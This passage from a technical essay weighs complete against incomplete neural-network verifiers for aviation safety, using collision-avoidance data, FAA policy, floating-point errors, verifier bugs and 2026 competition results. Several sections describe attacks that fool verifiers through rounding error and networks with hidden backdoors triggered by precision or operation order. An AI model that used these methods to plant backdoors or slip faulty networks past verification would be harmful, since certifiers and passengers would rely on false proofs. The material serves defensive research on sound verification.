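Completeness therefore reduces harm exactly when $f$ is greater than $r$. If an accepted component causes 0.001 accidents over its life and its fallback causes 0.003, accepting 200 more designs prevents 0.4 accidents. If the fallback causes only 0.0005, accepting them adds 0.1 accidents. Here $r$ and $f$ are averages over the 200 designs that only the complete verifier proves, which may differ from the 500 that both verifiers prove.

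The formula also shows some tension between two of the premises. If the property captures the hazard completely, an accepted component poses no risk from that hazard, so $r = 0$ and the change in harm is $-200f$. Harm therefore falls unless $f$ is also zero. In this case, the argument that completeness adds no safety requires a fallback with no risk.

Some fallbacks do come close to that. If an authority rejects the collision-avoidance system of a new drone and the drone never flies, it can't hit anybody. Approving more such drones adds some risk in exchange for whatever the flights are worth, and a complete verifier really does benefit only the applicant and its customers. (A drone that replaces helicopter flights is a different matter.)

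Airliners keep flying after a collision-avoidance system is rejected, with older equipment or none. Engineers measure such a system by its *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both crews follow its instructions. So $f$ can be many times $r$ when the alternative to a working system is no system.

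EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) makes a closer comparison, between TCAS II and ACAS Xa, using simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion hours of European flying. When the pilots obeyed their advisories, the safety benefit of ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% greater than that of TCAS II, depending on whether the other aircraft was broadcasting its position. When one pilot did not obey, it was about 47% greater. ACAS Xa also gave about 60% fewer resolution advisories. If an authority had rejected ACAS Xa, it would have kept airliners on the more dangerous system, which also gives more advisories.

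TCAS II was slightly more effective than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. EUROCONTROL judged this loss to be ten times smaller than the overall gain from ACAS Xa and recommended that Europe accept the new system. A European Union text published by EASA identifies ACAS Xa as the only version of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to TCAS II in European airspace. The authorities compared the new system with its fallback, TCAS II. They didn't ask for a proof that ACAS Xa was better in every encounter, which would have been impossible because it was worse in some.

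This example did not involve a neural network verifier. ACAS Xa uses a table of costs that engineers computed in advance, and the evidence for it comes from simulation and flight tests. But the example shows that a fallback already in service and backed by an international standard can be worse than the component waiting for approval.

The fallback tends to be worst on small aircraft. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions at one per 4 million flight hours in American general aviation (roughly, private and light commercial flying), compared with about one per 650 million for jet airliners worldwide. They list the lack of collision-avoidance equipment in small cockpits among the causes. Helicopters are in a similar position. Wagner reports that equipping a simulated helicopter with a developmental helicopter version of ACAS X more than halved the risk of a near mid-air collision,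 even with no change to the airliner's TCAS.

### The FAA's policy on equipment that nobody has to install

The FAA already uses this comparison in one of its policies. *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (FAA, 2016) covers devices that no regulation requires but that should measurably improve safety, such as traffic and terrain warnings, fire detectors and some autopilots. According to the FAA (2022), the approach grew out of a simplified approval for angle-of-attack indicators, which warn a pilot that the wing is close to stalling. The alternative to installing any of this equipment is flying the same aircraft without it.

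The FAA grants approval on the premise that the safety benefits outweigh the potential risks. Let $b$ be the harm that a device prevents and $m$ the harm that its failures cause, so the premise is $b > m$. If $f$ is the risk without the device, the risk with it is $r = f - b + m$, which is less than $f$ exactly when the premise holds.

An applicant who uses the simplified route must assume that the device will fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the effect on the aircraft and crew would be no worse than minor. This keeps $m$ small without any proof that the device works. The applicant must also state that the device is a supplement and may not replace required equipment. If the effect of a failure could be worse than minor, the usual safety analysis applies.

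The FAA lists how far it will lower software and hardware assurance levels for helicopters. Traffic collision-avoidance systems that only give the crew information go from level C to level D. Autopilots and stability systems normally start at level A, because a sudden full deflection of the controls could be catastrophic, and go down to level B.

An earlier version of the FAA's policy covered only helicopters. According to HAI Convention News' *FAA Backs Non-required Safety Items* (2013), the agency thought that extra risk to one helicopter in unusual conditions should not stop the rest of the fleet from benefiting. In *General Rotorcraft Update and Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)*, Lim (2017), an FAA representative, warns that fatal accidents increase both when too little rigour lets faults escape and when too much keeps safety improvements from reaching the fleet.

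Lim's figures on fuel systems suggest how much harm can result when a safety improvement is missing. In a study of fatal American helicopter accidents between 2008 and 2013, fire followed 39% of crashes of smaller helicopters with ordinary fuel systems, compared with 9% for those with crash-resistant systems. Burns caused 20% of the deaths in the first group and none in the second. The study did not control for other differences between the helicopters, but the gap is large.

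So at least one authority accepts that rejecting equipment can cost lives. Its solution, though, was to ask for less evidence, which is not the same as getting better proofs. In the pool of 1,000, asking for less evidence could mean approving all 500 of the designs that the incomplete verifier left undecided. If a violator carries risk $v$, the change in harm is

$$200\,(r - f) + 300\,(v - f)$$

With $r$ at 0.001 and $f$ at 0.003, as before, approving everything reduces harm as long as $v$ is below about 0.0043. So it can reduce harm even if a violator is over 40% more dangerous than the fallback. If failures are minor, as the simplified route requires, $v$ is probably not far above $f$, and formal proof adds little safety.

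If a violator could bring down an aircraft, $v$ may be thousands of times greater than $f$, and nobody should approve a design without a proof. A complete verifier is then the only way to accept the 200 good designs without the 300 bad ones. It improves safety most when the fallback is poor and a faulty component would be very dangerous. The FAA policy doesn't help in such cases, and it also excludes large airliners and all unmanned aircraft, including those ACAS Xu was designed for.

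### A wrong property reaches more designs

A verifier proves the property that engineers gave it, and that property can be wrong. Suppose it omits some situation, so 2% of the designs that satisfy it are dangerous. The incomplete verifier then accepts 10 dangerous designs and the complete one 14. The four extra designs contribute to $r$, so the comparison with the fallback already accounts for them on average. But the average doesn't show that one omission can affect every approved design at once. If the property doesn't cover an intruder that descends steeply, for example, all 700 designs may fail in the same encounter, whereas an older fallback will probably have different weaknesses.

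An incomplete verifier can also provide a safety margin by accident. If we multiply the output of the two-neuron network from earlier by a factor $k$, the true maximum is $0.5k$ and the triangle relaxation gives a bound of $0.75k$. Suppose the property to verify is that the output stays at or below 0.6. Branch and bound proves this for every $k$ up to 1.2. The triangle relaxation proves it only for $k$ up to 0.8, so the output of any network it verifies never exceeds 0.4.

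Suppose the engineers set the limit too high and the real danger starts just above 0.55. The complete verifier accepts the dangerous networks with $k$ between 1.1 and 1.2, while the incomplete verifier accepts none of them. Here the incomplete verifier is safer, even though both are sound.

Relying on this margin would be unwise because it comes from the looseness of the relaxation, which has nothing to do with the hazard. For a network whose ReLUs all stay in one phase, the triangle relaxation is exact and the margin disappears. Engineers who suspect that a limit is too high can lower it. With a limit of 0.5, branch and bound accepts every network with $k$ up to 1. All of these networks are safe, and they include those with $k$ between 0.8 and 1 that the triangle relaxation rejected under the higher limit.

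Collision avoidance shows how hard it can be to choose the right property. A reasonable-sounding requirement, such as a resolution advisory in every very close encounter, can favor the more dangerous system. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, TCAS II issued an advisory in 97% of very close encounters and ACAS Xa, the safer system, in only 85%. The encounters without an advisory all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found that the missing advisories did no harm. An authority that set the threshold at 90% would have approved TCAS II and rejected ACAS Xa.

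A property can also be true but useless. Wagner concluded that the airliner's TCAS "worked as designed" in the Washington collision. That design includes the property "No resolution advisory below 900 feet in a descent", which a verifier would have proved.

### The case for complete methods on safety grounds

Some researchers think completeness matters for safety. König calls complete methods preferable to incomplete ones, "especially in safety-critical applications", because they are arguably the most ambitious form of verification. With enough resources, they can determine whether any given property holds, which is a good reason to prefer them when someone has to act on the network whatever the verdict. For example, an engineer who must choose between two networks is better off knowing which one is faulty.

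Under a strict rule of no proof, no approval, König's reason for preferring complete verifiers is not enough, because a faulty network is rejected whether the verifier finds the fault or returns an inconclusive result. The preference is then justified only if one of the other premises is false, most plausibly the one about the fallback. König's results also show that complete methods can leave many questions unsettled in practice. On the 2,500 questions about handwritten digits, the three verifiers that run on graphics processors did much better than the other five, but all three settled only 948 of them.

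The best argument that completeness does add safety concerns what happens after a rejection. Engineers can replay a counterexample in a simulator, look for the gap in the training data that caused it and check whether their other networks have the same gap. They may also conclude that the network's answer was sensible and the property was wrong. An "unknown" gives them nothing to replay. A faulty network may then stay in use in a product that needs no certificate, and engineers may train the next one on the same flawed data.

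This could matter a great deal when most networks are faulty. König also tested verifiers on 2,500 robustness questions about ReLU networks that classify small colour photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. Together, the verifiers that ran on graphics processors settled 2,364 of the questions and found the network not robust in 2,262 of them. If a verifier could only answer "proved" or "unknown" about networks like these, nearly every "unknown" would be a case where the network had a real fault.

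Finding counterexamples doesn't require a complete verifier, though. Any search that runs the network on promising inputs can find them, as one did for the two-neuron network. VeriNet, one of the verifiers König tested, includes such a search, and developers can add one to an incomplete verifier just as easily. The extra computation a complete verifier needs is worthwhile only for faults that these searches miss.

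Any real failures behind an "unknown" result are likely to be in small, unusual parts of the input region, which ordinary testing would also miss. They harm nobody if the network is never deployed. But a network with such a fault passes its tests, so its "unknown" looks just like a false alarm, and reviewers are most likely to waive that kind of "unknown".

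## The first premise: a verifier that is never wrong when it says yes

The argument that completeness adds no safety starts from the premise that the verifier is sound, meaning that all its "proved" verdicts are true. Researchers establish soundness by proving a theorem about an algorithm, and the theorem usually assumes exact arithmetic with real numbers. But an applicant runs the verifier on a computer that rounds its results, then installs the network on another computer that may round differently. The verifier's code can also contain bugs. So even a verifier with a correct soundness theorem can approve a network that violates the property. A false approval is worse than an "unknown" because nobody has a reason to re-examine a component that comes with a proof.

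### Rounding in the verifier and in the product

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the usual format for running neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits. Just above $2^{24}$, which is 16,777,216, it can represent only even numbers. Szász and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the sum

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

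In single precision, adding the 1 gives 16,777,217, which the computer rounds back to 16,777,216, so the answer is 0. Double precision can store 16,777,217 exactly, so it gives the correct answer, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer subtracts before adding the 1.

Rounding errors in a trained network are usually tiny, but they matter when an output is close to its limit. A verifier that rounds may compute a bound just below the limit and report "proved" when the true maximum is just above it. Even if the true maximum is just below the limit, so that "proved" is correct for the real-number network, the product's computer may still produce an output above it.

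Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such cases on purpose. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the robustness question into an optimisation problem for a commercial solver. They trained two small image classifiers, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10 photographs, and took 32 images from each collection that MIPVerify had proved robust. They dimmed each image to just before the point where MIPVerify would stop proving it robust. Then they used MIPVerify to produce the permitted image that came closest to changing the network's answer, and randomly changed its pixels by up to 0.0000002 each until the running network misclassified it or the search ended without success.

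They tried this 320 times, across five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. In 82 attempts, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. Depending on the implementation, the attack worked on between 1 and 7 of the 32 digit images and between 6 and 25 of the photographs. It succeeded most often against a GPU method that gives up some accuracy for speed. Many attempts failed because solver timeouts kept the search from getting close enough to the edge. The attack always succeeded when the correct class led by less than 0.00000083 on the image MIPVerify supplied.

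Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the digits. It proved 29 of the 32 original images robust and none of the dimmed ones, while MIPVerify proved all 64 robust. For at least seven of the dimmed images, "unknown" was the better answer, because the researchers had found a violation on at least one implementation. The other "unknown" results may have been false alarms.

### Slack as a safety margin

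CROWN avoided these errors because it is imprecise. To prove robustness, it calculates a lower bound on the correct class's lead over its closest rival. Suppose this bound is too low by $g$. CROWN reports "proved" only if the bound is above zero, so the true lead must be greater than $g$, and rounding can make the proof false only if it shifts the result by more than $g$. MIPVerify calculates the lead almost exactly, so it accepts any lead above zero, however small.

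This protection disappears when every ReLU stays in one phase, and Jia and Rinard built a network where that happens. One class has a fixed score of 0.0000001. The other class's score comes from a neuron whose bias they set so that, in exact arithmetic, it just fails to switch on. CROWN proved that the neuron stays off and that the network is therefore robust. On a computer, rounding errors can switch the neuron on and change the answer, and Jia and Rinard found inputs that caused this on all five implementations. An attacker could hide the suspiciously small scores by multiplying them by ten million at the end.

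*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether slack is enough for ordinary networks. It uses an incomplete verifier by Tobler and colleagues, which relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. The verifier certifies an image if the winning class leads by more than this constant times the permitted perturbation. It calculates in exact fractions, and its code has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so a false certificate can come only from rounding in the network itself.

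Murray searched around every certified test image for three normally trained classifiers and found no violations at the standard perturbation sizes of 0.14 to 0.3. The search found false certificates only for perturbations of about 0.000002 or less. Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect at the output. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. In single precision, small values are lost to rounding when combined with such large ones, and 24 of the certified images had a misclassified neighbour. On a CIFAR-10 classifier altered in the same way, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of the total. Each altered network lost less than two percentage points of test accuracy, so ordinary testing might not raise suspicion.

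So slack seems to be enough for networks that nobody has tampered with, at least for these three. But it offers no guarantee, because the verifier's calculation does not distinguish the unaltered network from the altered one.

### Do the extra designs have thinner margins?

Jia and Rinard's experiment suggests that the designs only a complete verifier can prove may be the ones closest to breaking the property, which would make their proofs the most likely to be false because of small errors. If so, switching to a complete verifier would add the riskiest proofs to the accepted set.

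An incomplete verifier proves a design only if the design's margin is larger than the verifier's slack, so any design it misses has a margin smaller than the slack. But slack varies from network to network. A design with many undecided ReLUs can have a comfortable margin and still get an "unknown", and CROWN accepted Jia and Rinard's constructed network, which had almost no margin.

A thinner margin can also be far larger than any rounding error. In the earlier example of the two-neuron network with its output multiplied by $k$, the extra designs have $k$ between 0.8 and 1.2 and margins between 0 and 0.2. An error of 0.0000001 in the output matters only if $k$ is within 0.0000002 of 1.2. If the extra designs are spread evenly over their range, the error matters for one in two million of them.

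Real designs may not be spread evenly. Jia and Rinard prove that any continuous network has inputs with arbitrarily thin margins if it is robust somewhere and doesn't always give the same answer. An attacker can look for these inputs, and an engineer who keeps adjusting a network until the verifier reports "proved" may end up near one by accident.

Neither experiment measured how common thin margins are. Jia and Rinard chose their dimmed images for their thin margins, and they did not report the margins of the three original digits that only MIPVerify proved. Murray tested only an incomplete verifier. To fill this gap, an experiment would need to collect properties that only complete verifiers can prove, calculate their margins and compare these with the rounding errors of the deployed network. Until someone does this, the inference is plausible for designs chosen to be at the limit but unsupported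 for ordinary ones.

### Networks that change when deployed

Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the whole problem, because the product may not compute the function that the verifier checked. Szász and colleagues demonstrated this with sabotaged digit classifiers. They added a neuron that computes a sum like $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ and used its result to switch on a backdoor. One of these networks was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

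The behavior of other versions depended on the order in which the computer added numbers. One misclassified nearly all images when PyTorch processed them one at a time on a GPU, but worked normally when PyTorch processed them ten at a time.

The researchers tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All of them missed the backdoor that reacts to precision and the hardest of the three backdoors that react to order. Even DeepPoly and DeepZ, which are incomplete, missed both, so their slack did not help. On a backdoor of medium difficulty, DeepPoly, DeepZ and two complete verifiers built on them succeeded where the others failed. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, possibly helped by wider intervals.

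They also report results for an older attack by Zombori and colleagues, which exploits numerical errors inside the verifier. The attack worked only on verifiers that use an optimisation solver. It failed against the 64-bit version of β-CROWN, which is complete but uses bounds and splitting instead. This suggests that a verifier's vulnerability to such attacks depends more on how it does its calculations than on whether it is complete.

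The file that a verifier reads doesn't specify how the product will do its calculations. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard format for exchanging networks, has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. An applicant can avoid much of this problem by fixing the processor, the precision and the order of operations, and by using a verifier that follows them exactly. Moving the network to a different processor could then require a new proof.

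### Bugs and wrong verdicts

A bug can make a verifier approve a network that breaks the property by a wide margin, so neither slack nor careful rounding protects against such a bug. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs on 912 neural network problems with known answers. The tools gave a definite answer in only about 14% of the 7,296 runs, yet 225 runs (3% of the total) produced a wrong verdict.

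Most of these errors were harmless to safety. In 215 cases, a tool reported a violation that did not exist. The other 10 were false proofs of safety, all from a tool called PeSCo. The eight tools together declared a program safe 265 times, so about 4% of those verdicts were false.

The same work traces the history of ESBMC, one of the better tools. ESBMC's 2022 and 2023 versions declared many more programs safe than earlier versions had, and a large share of these verdicts were wrong. The cause was a faulty implementation of a proof method unrelated to neural networks. The developers discovered the fault only when an earlier edition of the benchmark appeared, and the number of wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to zero.

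Specialised neural network verifiers also make mistakes. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted the following:

| Tool | Correct verdicts | Wrong or unsupported results |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

SobolBox had two such results, CORA had one, and the other five tools, including second-placed Vibecheck, had none. The counts include both false proofs and violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample, but only the false proofs would let a bad network through.

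The detailed results only partly separate false proofs from missing counterexamples. NeuralSAT collected 86 of its 94 errors on safeNLP, a set of 1,080 questions about small text classifiers. Two other tools settled all of these questions and found 418 properties true and 662 false. NeuralSAT received credit for 390 of the true ones, so at most 28 of its 86 errors concern true properties and at least 58 concern false ones. Each of those 58 could be either kind of error. If all 94 errors were false proofs, about one in 18 of NeuralSAT's "proved" verdicts would be false. For α,β-CROWN, the worst case is one in 1,983.

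Agate's 955 errors are probably not false proofs. On safeNLP it had 661 errors, almost exactly the number of false properties, yet it proved only 162 of the 418 true ones. A tool that issued proofs too readily would have proved more of the true properties too. Agate also received no credit for any counterexample in the track, which suggests that it detected violations but failed to supply valid inputs.

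These figures can leave out false proofs, because a false "proved" counts as correct when no tool finds a counterexample and nobody knows the right answer in advance.

### What false proofs do to the argument

If verifiers can be wrong, switching to a complete one may reduce safety. A complete verifier often contains an incomplete one and adds a search on top, so it has more code that can fail. In the earlier pool of 1,000 designs, accepting 200 more good ones prevented 0.4 accidents, assuming each causes 0.001 accidents and its fallback would cause 0.003. Suppose the complete verifier also gives false proofs for three of the 300 violators, while the incomplete one makes no errors. The three violators outweigh the benefit if each causes more than about 0.14 accidents over its life, as a violator that could bring down an aircraft might well do.

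A complete verifier can also improve safety by helping to expose errors. If an incomplete verifier wrongly proves a property, a complete one may find a counterexample, which engineers can replay on the product's own hardware. The argument leaves out this benefit because its premise is that the incomplete verifier is never wrong when it proves a property.

Running many verifiers and accepting a proof from any one of them is safe only if every tool is sound. Otherwise, the applicant accumulates the false proofs of every tool. Requiring two independent tools to agree would remove many of these errors but would also produce more "unknown" results. It would not have caught the backdoors that all eight verifiers missed.

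### Rounding outwards

The standard remedy for rounding errors is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always lies between them. This accounts for rounding only in the verifier's own calculations. To cover the deployed network as well, the verifier must allow for the largest rounding error the network could make on any input in the region.

Murray built a verifier that does both and measured how many certificates it loses. The last column shows how many it recovers by also running the network in double precision to measure the errors more closely.

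| Test set | Certified assuming exact arithmetic | Certified allowing for rounding | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

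The remedy removes few certificates for most of these networks but more than half for CIFAR-10. Few if any of the lost certificates were false, so although the remedy makes the verifier sound, most of the rejections it adds are false alarms. Each check takes a few milliseconds. The new verifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified none of the sabotaged networks at the standard perturbation sizes.

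The method still handles only fully connected ReLU networks under standard rounding rules, and it certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the 2,000 lines of Python that apply it. ERAN, the only comparable public tool Murray knew of, certified almost nothing in single precision on four of the five image classifiers compared.

An easier but less reliable fix is to verify a network for perturbations of 0.1 and claim robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because a network can amplify rounding errors by any amount. They prefer networks that use only coarse, evenly spaced values, so that the verifier and the product can calculate exactly the same result. But they noted in 2020 that researchers had studied the training and verification of such networks much less.

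### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write down its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. For the two-neuron network and the property "$y$ is at most 0.6", this *proof certificate* would record the cut at $x = 0$ and the inequalities that settle each half. On the left, $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 \ge 0$, so $y \le 0$. On the right, $h_1 = x$, and the certificate tells the checker to add $h_2 \ge 0$ and $h_2 \ge x - 0.5$. This gives $2h_2 \ge x - 0.5$, and therefore

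$$y = x - 2h_2 \le x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$$

The checker confirms that the two halves cover the whole region and does the additions in exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the cut. If a bug leads the verifier to a false conclusion, the certificate fails the check, so the authority has to trust only the checker.

The certificate needs an entry for every case that branch and bound settles, so it grows with the number of cases. Ladner and colleagues note that research on such certificates is growing, but the competition treats them as a longer-term goal. In 2026, tools had to support their counterexamples but not their proofs, so the results don't show how many proofs the tools could certify or how much extra time certifying them would take.

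A certificate normally describes the network in real arithmetic, so a network could have a valid certificate and still contain a backdoor that activates only in single-precision arithmetic.

### Test questions with hidden counterexamples

Developers can look for false proofs by giving a verifier questions whose answers they already know. The α,β-CROWN team created SoundnessBench for this purpose. It contains small networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary search methods rarely find. If a verifier reports "proved" where a counterexample was planted, developers know the proof is false.

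The 2026 competition included 60 SoundnessBench questions. Five tools each proved 14 properties, the most of any tool. α,β-CROWN also found counterexamples to 45 others, and its only error in the competition was on the remaining question. NeuralSAT found 13 counterexamples and made eight errors. CORA made no errors, but it found no counterexamples and left 46 questions unanswered.

These tests are quick to run, since all 60 questions fit within the competition's six-hour limit, and they led to repairs in ESBMC. But SoundnessBench covers only simple architectures, and a verifier that passes may still have bugs that the 60 questions don't trigger.

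## How often the verifier rejects a network that is in fact safe

In the illustrative pool of 1,000 designs, the incomplete verifier failed to prove that 200 of the 700 safe ones were safe. In practice, verifiers fail to prove from about 1% to nearly all of the properties that are true, depending on the network, the size of the input region and the time allowed.

### Counting false alarms

When a verifier returns "unknown", the property may be true or false, so counting false alarms requires a second, stronger verifier. The experimenter runs a fast relaxation on a set of properties, then runs an exact method on the same network and properties. A false alarm is any property that the relaxation reports as "unknown" and the exact method proves.

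The exact method usually leaves some properties undecided too, and these limit the precision of the count. Suppose the relaxation proves $R$ properties, and the exact method proves $E$, including all of those $R$, and leaves $U$ undecided. The number of true properties is then between $E$ and $E + U$, so the share of them that the relaxation missed lies between

$$1 - \frac{R}{E} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{R}{E + U}$$

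The bounds on the false rejection rate can be wide. Ladner and colleagues report that one set of problems in the 2026 competition has 180 robustness properties of image classifiers to check, with about 30 seconds for each. A tool that uses only relaxations proved 21 of them. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, proved 25, refuted 127 and left 28 undecided. So the relaxation-only tool failed to prove between 16% and 60% of the true properties, depending on how many of the 28 undecided ones are true.

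A reviewer who receives an "unknown" verdict needs to know what share of "unknown" verdicts are false alarms. In the pool of 1,000, that share was 40%, although the verifier returned "unknown" for only 29% of the safe networks.

### Seven problem sets with known answers

The relaxation-only tool is SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered as a deliberately minimal baseline. It first searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, tries two relaxations. CROWN encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines, and α-CROWN then adjusts the slope of the lower line to tighten the bounds. If neither gives a proof, SuperSimple returns "unknown". α,β-CROWN builds on the same relaxations and adds branch and bound, so comparing the two tools mostly measures what branch and bound adds.

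α,β-CROWN settled every property in the seven sets below, so the false alarms can be counted exactly. The table leaves out two further sets whose authors constructed the problems to test verifiers.

| Problem set | True properties | Proved by relaxation alone | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 121 | 120 | 1 (1%) |
| Digits under realistic distortion | 64 | 53 | 11 (17%) |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 139 | 54 | 85 (61%) |
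| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 418 | 161 | 257 (61%) |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 59 | 14 | 45 (76%) |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 194 | 26 | 168 (87%) |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 6 | 0 | 6 (100%) |

Overall, the relaxations failed to prove 573 of 1,001 true properties. Some of these failures may have causes other than the relaxations themselves, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the published results don't separate an "unknown" from a timeout or a crash. An applicant would have no proof in any of these cases.

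The size of the input region probably explains much of the variation in false-alarm rates. The safety certificates have to hold over a controller's whole range of states, and the ACAS Xu properties also cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed. Over regions this large, many ReLUs can be either active or inactive, and the relaxation's errors accumulate. If this is right, false alarms are most common for the kind of property an aviation authority is most likely to ask for.

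SuperSimple left 582 properties in these sets undecided, and 573 of them were true. Its search had already found almost all the violations, so 98% of its "unknown" results were false alarms. The other nine properties were violated, and all nine came from the collision-avoidance networks. A reviewer who had learned from the other six sets to accept "unknown" results would have approved all nine.

These rates are per property, and a component may need many proofs. If it needs 100, and the verifier independently fails to prove each true property with 1% probability, the chance of getting all 100 proofs is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In practice, these failures are unlikely to be independent, because a network that is hard to verify on one property will often be hard to verify on others. Still, the relaxations proved all but one of the 121 properties in the malware set, so an applicant that needed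 every proof would have been one short.

### The limits of a tighter relaxation

Researchers have known since 2019 that improving the relaxation can reduce false rejections only up to a limit. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman and colleagues (2019) showed that many fast verifiers approximate the same problem, in which a separate convex set replaces each neuron. For ReLUs, the tightest such set is the triangle. They then solved that problem exactly, using more than 22 years of processor time, to measure how much tightness the approximations lost.

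Solving the relaxation exactly made little difference, and a large gap remained between the number of images it could prove robust and the number that an attack failed to break. The triangle bound on the two-neuron network falls short in the same way. The barrier applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately and never split the problem into cases.

Splitting does not always help as much as it did on ACAS Xu. *Veriphi* (2026) compares methods on image classifiers and finds that β-CROWN, which can account for splits, improves on plain CROWN by up to 9%, with α-CROWN in between.

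The choice of verifier can also change which network looks best. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) varies one training setting for a CIFAR-10 classifier and measures certified accuracy with relaxations and with branch and bound. For small perturbations, the two measures peak at different settings, so an engineer who tuned the network with relaxations, which need less compute, would choose a different setting than one who used branch and bound.

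### What exact methods now settle

Exact methods now settle properties of the ACAS Xu networks much faster and more reliably than they once did. When researchers first checked these properties in 2017, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than six seconds for each of the first 50. Two people built another, Vibecheck, in two months using an AI coding assistant.

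The false alarms on these networks are now avoidable, because an applicant whose relaxation returned "unknown" on one of the 85 true properties could switch to a free tool and get a proof within two minutes.

The competition's scores are a poor guide for an applicant choosing a tool. A tool that leaves a property undecided misses only the 10 points it might have won, but an applicant may lose the approval. The competition also rewards a counterexample as highly as a proof. On a set of 45 questions about traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN earned full marks with 36 counterexamples and no proofs. On the text classifiers, SuperSimple earned 76% of the top score, although it proved only 39% of the true properties. An applicant that believes its network is safe should compare tools by the number of proofs.

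### Image classifiers that stay undecided

Exact methods still fail to decide many cases on larger networks. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that Kaulen had trained to be easy to verify. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Perturbations could change each pixel by up to 1, 2 or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. All figures are percentages of the test images.

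| Images and perturbation | Network | Correct | Proved robust | Undecided | Proved or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
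| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 hit the 1,000-second limit. Together they used about 830 hours of computing without producing an answer.

In the first pair, the narrower network scores higher if "unknown" counts as a failure (66.04% to 60.28%), but the wider one would score higher if every undecided case were robust (74.61% to 72.62%). The wider network is also more accurate on unaltered images, so an authority that insists on proof may steer the applicant towards the worse network.

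Whether it does depends on how many undecided cases are robust. Let $p$ be that share for the narrower network and $q$ for the wider one. The wider network is the more robust when

$$60.28 + 14.33\,q > 66.04 + 6.58\,p$$

If the two shares are equal, the wider network wins when they exceed about 74%. If they differ, the wider network needs a $q$ above 40% to win even when none of the narrower network's undecided cases are robust, and it is certain to win with a $q$ above 86%. SuperSimple's results on the seven sets with known answers are only weak evidence for the wider network. There, 98% of the undecided properties were true, but only a relaxation had failed to decide them, whereas the cases here remained undecided after 1,000 seconds of branch and bound.

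The ranking in the other two pairs is the same whether the undecided cases all count as failures or all as successes. The narrower network leads on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the wider one leads on TinyImageNet.

The 2026 competition included 60 questions about these networks, 18 of them from runs that had timed out. With an average of six minutes per question, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck settled 33, while no other tool settled more than 20. At least some of the original timeouts will probably stay unresolved until someone finds a better algorithm.

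### Using attacks to bound the error

If an attack finds a misclassified image within the permitted perturbation, the network is not robust on the original image. The true share of robust images therefore lies between the share that a verifier proves robust and the share for which the attack finds no such image. The gap between the two is the largest share of images that the verifier could be wrongly rejecting.

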